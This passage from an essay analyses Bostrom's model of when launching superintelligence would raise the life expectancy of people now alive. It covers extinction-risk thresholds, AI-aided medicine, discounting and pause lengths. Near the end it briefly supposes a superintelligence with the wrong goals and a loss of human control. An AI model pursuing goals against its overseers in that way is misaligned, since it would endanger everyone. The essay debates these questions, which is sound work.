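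A third commenter said it was absurd to recommend an immediate launch with a 50% risk of catastrophe and safety improving by 1% a year, if superintelligence would probably be able to recover people from preserved brains. In Bostrom's simplest model, a year's delay at those settings lowers the risk by half a percentage point. But about 2.5% of the population would die during that year, and each of them had a 50% chance of surviving the launch, so the loss is about 1.25 percentage points. Delay becomes worthwhile only if preservation saves nearly 60% of the people who die during the wait. The commenter is right if revival is very likely and almost everyone is preserved. At the neuroscientists' estimate of 40%, even preserving everyone wouldn't be enough.

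Bostrom replied that the social obstacles seem formidable and that "uptake remains negligible". He suggested that the thought of a long break from their lives and everyone they know puts some people off. He is probably right that preservation won't save many people unless attitudes change a lot. A government could help by paying for it and letting hospitals prepare before a patient dies, but no government has shown much interest.

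Low uptake matters less to someone deciding only for herself, because she can sign up whatever other people do. On the projection used here, a 75-year-old has only about a 3% chance of living to 2050, so even a modest chance of revival could improve her prospects more than a treatment that arrived that year.

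## What each answer does to the person-affecting verdict

Someone who counts only the interests of existing people has to compare the years of life a ban would take from those people with the years it would save by keeping everyone alive. Bostrom has a simple way to make this comparison, but his main figures leave out what AI tools might achieve.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average living person about 40 more years. He gets this by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of roughly 73. With it, he assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the open-ended gain and can expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises average remaining life when

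(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. The threshold is so high because even a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise kill the patient. When a commenter took his model to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, Bostrom replied that it shows only the conditions under which life expectancy would rise. It doesn't account for, for instance, how the extra years are shared out or the possibility that people value an additional year less when they already expect many.

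Few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. Bostrom's later models account for this reluctance with a figure from health economics. Using the same figure in the simple comparison lowers the threshold only from 97% to 93%.

### If tools might work too

The simple comparison gives people no chance of a greatly extended life under a ban. We can change that, although the resulting figures are our own arithmetic and not Bostrom's. Let s be the chance that a living person gets the open-ended gain under a ban. It combines the chance that scientists with AI tools find the treatments and the chance that the person lives long enough to receive them. The threshold becomes

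1 − [40(1 − s) + 1,400s] ÷ 1,400

It is about 87% if s is 10%, 49% if s is 50%, and 10% if s is 90%.

So whether a ban gives someone the longer life expectancy depends on how likely the tools are to work. If she puts the risk of extinction at 10%, she would have to be about 90% sure of getting the treatments under a ban, but if she puts it at 50%, she would need to be only about 49% sure.

Smaller gains from tools barely change the threshold. If tools added only 20 years to everyone's life, it would still be about 96%, and with 50 extra years it would be about 94%. Either gain would matter a great deal to the people who got it, but both are small compared with 1,400 years. A 20-year gain would affect the result much more if it kept people alive until tools produced something better, and that possibility belongs in s.

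### If superintelligence might fail

Bostrom's comparison also assumes that superintelligence delivers the treatments to everyone who survives its launch. Let r be the chance that it does so for a given survivor. If survivors who don't get the treatments live another 40 years on average, the threshold is

1 − [40(1 − s) + 1,400s] ÷ [40(1 − r) + 1,400r]

The table shows the highest risk of extinction at which launching would still raise life expectancy.

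| Chance of the gain under a ban (s) | r = 10% | r = 50% | r = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77% | 94% | 97% |
| 10% | 0% | 76% | 87% |
| 50% | None | 0% | 49% |
| 90% | None | None | 10% |

"None" means a ban gives the longer life expectancy even if superintelligence is perfectly safe. This could happen if, for instance, the people who controlled the superintelligence kept the treatments for themselves.

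When r and s are equal, the threshold is zero, because launching adds a risk without adding any years. The verdict therefore depends on how the two paths compare, not on what tools could achieve alone. Someone who thinks tools would be enough and someone who thinks no AI could help in time can both conclude that they would lose very little from a ban.

But the second person has to be extremely confident. If superintelligence had just a 1% chance of delivering the open-ended gain and tools had none, launching would still raise life expectancy at any risk below 25%. Critics such as Miller give good reasons to doubt a quick cure, but not reasons to be more than 99% sure there won't be one within our lifetimes. Their case against launching is stronger if they can show that tools would have about the same chance. They could also reasonably distrust a calculation in which a 1% chance of a very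 long life justifies a large risk of killing everyone.

### Caring less about distant years

The thresholds are so high partly because a year of life in the 33rd century counts as much as next year. Many people care less about years that are further away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one now.

If m is a constant yearly death rate and d is the discount rate, remaining life is worth 1 ÷ (m + d) years. At a 3% discount rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 and 1,400 expected years are worth about 33, so the longer life is worth less than twice what people already have.

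If superintelligence is certain to deliver the gain, the threshold falls to about 44% when tools achieve nothing. It is about 34% if tools add 20 years for everyone, and 22% if they give each person a 50% chance of the open-ended gain. The first figure fits Bostrom's table at this discount rate, where the best policy when safety research makes no progress is to launch at once if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%.

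Discounting also gives modest treatments more weight. Twenty extra years from tools lower the threshold by about one percentage point when every year counts equally, but by ten points at a 3% discount rate. A very small chance of the gain from superintelligence matters less with discounting. If superintelligence had a 1% chance of delivering that gain and tools had none, a person who discounted at 3% would accept a risk of less than 1%.

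Two people could therefore agree on all the biology and on a 60% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, yet disagree about a ban because only one of them discounts the future.

### How a cure would change the best pause

People could also launch superintelligence later, when it might be safer. Bostrom calculates the best length of pause once AGI is available, then asks what would happen if the yearly death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 at that moment. This would be like AI tools succeeding completely before anyone launched superintelligence.

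The table gives the best pause length, in years, from Bostrom's figures for a world where AGI is available today. The columns show the risk of catastrophe at the start of the pause.

| Death rate and discount rate | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present death rate, 3% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Death rate collapses, 3% | 1.3 | 6.3 | 18.0 | 24.7 |
| Death rate collapses, 1.5% | 5.1 | 14.9 | 33.8 | 41.2 |

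Several of the pauses are 1.3 or 6.3 years because he assumes safety progress slows sharply at those points. The last row changes the discount rate as well as the death rate, so the cure doesn't explain all of the difference between the first row and the last.

The effect is usually smaller if AGI is further off, because researchers will have reduced some of the risk by then. If AGI arrives in ten years and the initial risk is 50%, the cure lengthens the best pause only from 1.3 to 1.5 years at a 3% discount rate. At a 1.5% discount rate, the best pause with a cure is 6.3 years.

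The longest pause in the two tables that assume a cure is 43 years. So even if tools stopped aging completely, Bostrom's model would favor a delay over a permanent ban. But this conclusion also assumes that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, and that safety keeps improving by 2% a year however long people wait. If life after the launch were no better and no longer, a person in his model would never have a reason to accept the risk.

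Bostrom also tries doubling the death rate, in case near-AGI systems make the world more dangerous. For an initial risk of 80%, this shortens the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6. AI tools could therefore strengthen the case for waiting if they produced new medicines, or weaken it if they produced new weapons.

### A 20-year-old and an 80-year-old

Remaining life expectancy varies widely around the 40-year average. On the death rates used earlier to illustrate the Gompertz law, a 20-year-old can expect about 59 more years and an 80-year-old about nine. If tools achieve nothing and superintelligence is certain to deliver the open-ended gain, their thresholds are close, at 96% and 99%, because both have little time left compared with 1,400 years. A 3% discount rate lowers the thresholds to about 17% for the 20-year-old and 77% for the 80-year-old.

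When tools succeed also affects the two people very differently. Suppose superintelligence could deliver the open-ended gain at once, and scientists with tools would deliver the same gain later. The table shows the thresholds for people of three ages, assuming that every year counts equally and nothing else changes death rates.

| Tools deliver the gain in | Aged 20 now | Aged 40 now | Aged 80 now |
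|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | Under 1% | 10% | 98% |
| 2075 | 17% | 71% | 99% |
| 2100 | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| Never | 96% | 97% | 99% |

A 20-year-old has about a 98% chance of living to 2050. If tools would stop aging by then, she would be foolish to accept even a 1% risk of extinction to get the treatment now. An 80-year-old has less than a 1% chance of living that long, so success in 2050 would do almost nothing for him. Better forecasts of what tools can do wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they could accept the same forecast and still want different things.

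But the 80-year-old's high threshold depends on superintelligence arriving soon. If superintelligence and its treatments were 20 years away, he would have only about a 5% chance of living to receive them, so he would lose little from a ban.

Someone deciding for everyone has to choose how much weight to give each person. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch, since the old and the sick have the least time left. He adds that if a breakthrough is coming without AGI, people who will die just before it are especially unlucky, which strengthens their claim to priority. A cure expected in 2050 would weaken most young people's reasons to want superintelligence soon, but it might strengthen old people's claim to priority.

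Some people think that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more. This view would give more weight to the young, and so favor a longer wait for superintelligence. Bostrom thinks people find it plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which rejuvenation would at least partly remove. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but not that they would risk everyone else's lives to get more of it.

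Many 80-year-olds would refuse that risk for the sake of their grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people also care about their parents and grandparents, and that the two concerns may roughly cancel out. That may be true across the whole population, but few 80-year-olds have living parents, so their concern for family mostly favors waiting.

### When a ban would be a death sentence

A ban is close to a death sentence for someone if superintelligence would probably have saved her and she has almost no other hope. Suppose launching superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction and survivors have an 80% chance of getting the treatments, which gives her a 64% chance of being saved. If her chance under a ban is 2%, the ban takes away nearly all of her chance of escaping death from aging. If it is 60%, she loses only four percentage points and avoids a 20% risk of dying almost at once,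 so "modest loss" is a fair description.

The stronger claim that a ban would condemn everyone now alive depends on two assumptions. Superintelligence would have to arrive within a few years, because otherwise most of the oldest people would die with or without a ban. AI tools would also have to fail to greatly extend lives for most of the century, because otherwise many of today's children would live to benefit from them. Either assumption could be true, but people who make the claim seldom argue for both.

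A ban could be a large loss for older people even if tools would eventually succeed. If superintelligence could provide the treatments now and tools would take ten years longer, nearly 60% of today's 80-year-olds would die during the delay.

Some commenters on Bostrom's paper disagreed about whether such a delay would be a harm. One called it a forgone benefit, pointing out that patients can't sue a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure. Another answered that a government that forcibly stops the research is more like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. The second comparison fits a ban better, because a ban would stop people who want to continue. But an operation doesn't usually put the whole world at risk, and a government can be justified in stopping the search for a cure if the search might kill everyone.

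### What years of life leave out

Bostrom also allows for quality of life. Even if tools were certain to deliver the same number of years, the threshold would be 50% if life after superintelligence were twice as good as life under a ban, and 90% if it were ten times as good. A person who expects such an improvement could want superintelligence even after tools had defeated aging, but her reason would no longer be to avoid death.

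Superintelligence could also make life worse. If its owners kept large numbers of people in permanent servitude, as one commenter feared, the prospect of living 1,400 years would count against launching it. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the risk of extinction could be lower than the risk of losing control.

Average years of life also don't distinguish between very different ways of dying. A commenter imagined killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would find this horrible, but it gives the same average as a 97% risk of killing everyone. The commenter thought the gamble was even worse, since it would probably leave nobody to carry on. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technology to progress. That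 seems right, but then life expectancy can't settle the question even for someone who cares only about people alive today.

Many of those people also want humanity to outlive them. A person-affecting view can count this wish, because it belongs to people who already exist, but a sum of their years leaves it out. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic timing model, without discounting, for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the future safer for later generations. With an initial risk of 20% that fell by 10% a year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. The delay was at least four years in every case the commenter tried. For people who would give up half of their life expectancy, it was at least 28 years, and in some cases where safety improved little or not at all, they would never launch.

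Most of these results are still delays rather than a permanent ban, and the commenter assumed the size of the sacrifice. Another commenter doubted that most people care so much about later generations, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked directly, didn't rate human extinction as uniquely bad. But people who have fewer children may still care deeply about the ones they have. Giving up 112 years out of 1,120 would also leave them with far longer lives than anyone has now.
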